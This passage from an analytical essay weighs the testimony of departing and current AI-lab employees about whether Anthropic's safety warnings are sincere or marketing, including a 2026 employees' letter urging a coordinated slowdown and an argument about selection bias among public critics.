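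Coxon is a good witness against the view, held by many people, that such warnings are marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is somewhat sympathetic to that view. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

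His account of how Anthropic behaved is more favourable than his post suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would do in future. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh, who had a different job at the company, made the same observation, but he published after Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views and may have had it in mind.

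Two current employees backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff at AI developers worry more than junior staff. He thinks commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep the companies developing AI, but did not say how much each contributes. Senior staff usually own more shares and so have more reason to play down the danger, which makes his remark hard to reconcile with simple greed. They could still be rationalizing, though, since Zarkesh's account is about people who are afraid and carry on.

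### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The number of signers later passed 1,300. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

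The letter shows that many people inside the companies would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, as sincere believers in the danger should. It is weak evidence of courage, because they risked little by signing it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and in June Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. Signing a call for everybody to slow down also leaves each person free to keep working. The companies employ many thousands of people who did not sign, and we can't tell whether they disagreed, did not care or preferred to keep quiet.

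### People who leave and people who stay

Former employees who speak out are not a fair sample of a company's staff, so a resignation letter can establish that a view exists inside the company but not that it is common. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 staff think it is fooling itself, and that 2% of them resign and publicly criticize it, while only 0.1% of the other 700 resign and publicly defend it. On average there would be 6 critics for every 0.7 defenders, so about 90% of the public letters would be critical even though 70% of the staff disagreed with them.

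Cushman's account of how people rationalize their actions afterward applies to quitting a laboratory as well as to building AI. Zarkesh says his reservations grew stronger during three months of talking to safety researchers, journalists and people at other laboratories, many of whom would have welcomed those reservations. He may have taken on their shared biases in place of those he had shared with his former colleagues.

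Vague testimony deserves even less weight. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned and warned that the world was in peril. He wrote that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say specifically why he was leaving. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same month, but nothing he wrote connects that decision to his resignation.

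People who stay at a company own shares in it and have colleagues they would like to keep. People who join may also show their explanations to the company first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shared the essay with the communications staff of both organisations, though he spoke only for himself. We should therefore give most weight to statements that go against the speaker's position, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or Zarkesh's praise for a company he thinks does harm. But Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that even an alarming admission can serve a company, so people can reasonably suspect marketing or an attempt to win favourable rules. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.

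Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, and Coxon, who left and gave up his shares, all say that people there fear the technology they are building. Marks and Coxon also cite distrust of rivals as a reason for continuing. Neither the views of people who choose to leave nor a financial stake in the company can explain this agreement, so outright lying about the danger is an unlikely explanation of Anthropic's conduct.

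In a November 2026 essay on LessWrong, the critic CA23 inferred from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race and then use its lead to work on alignment. The insiders are less helpful on whether it has such a plan. Zarkesh describes something closer to drift, with each step towards the frontier making the next easier to accept. Anthropic would behave the same way in either case until the time came to stop, and a real plan would need a rule for recognising that time. Neither Zarkesh nor Coxon mentions such a rule, but they might not have known about it, since one ran infrastructure and the other was there for four months.
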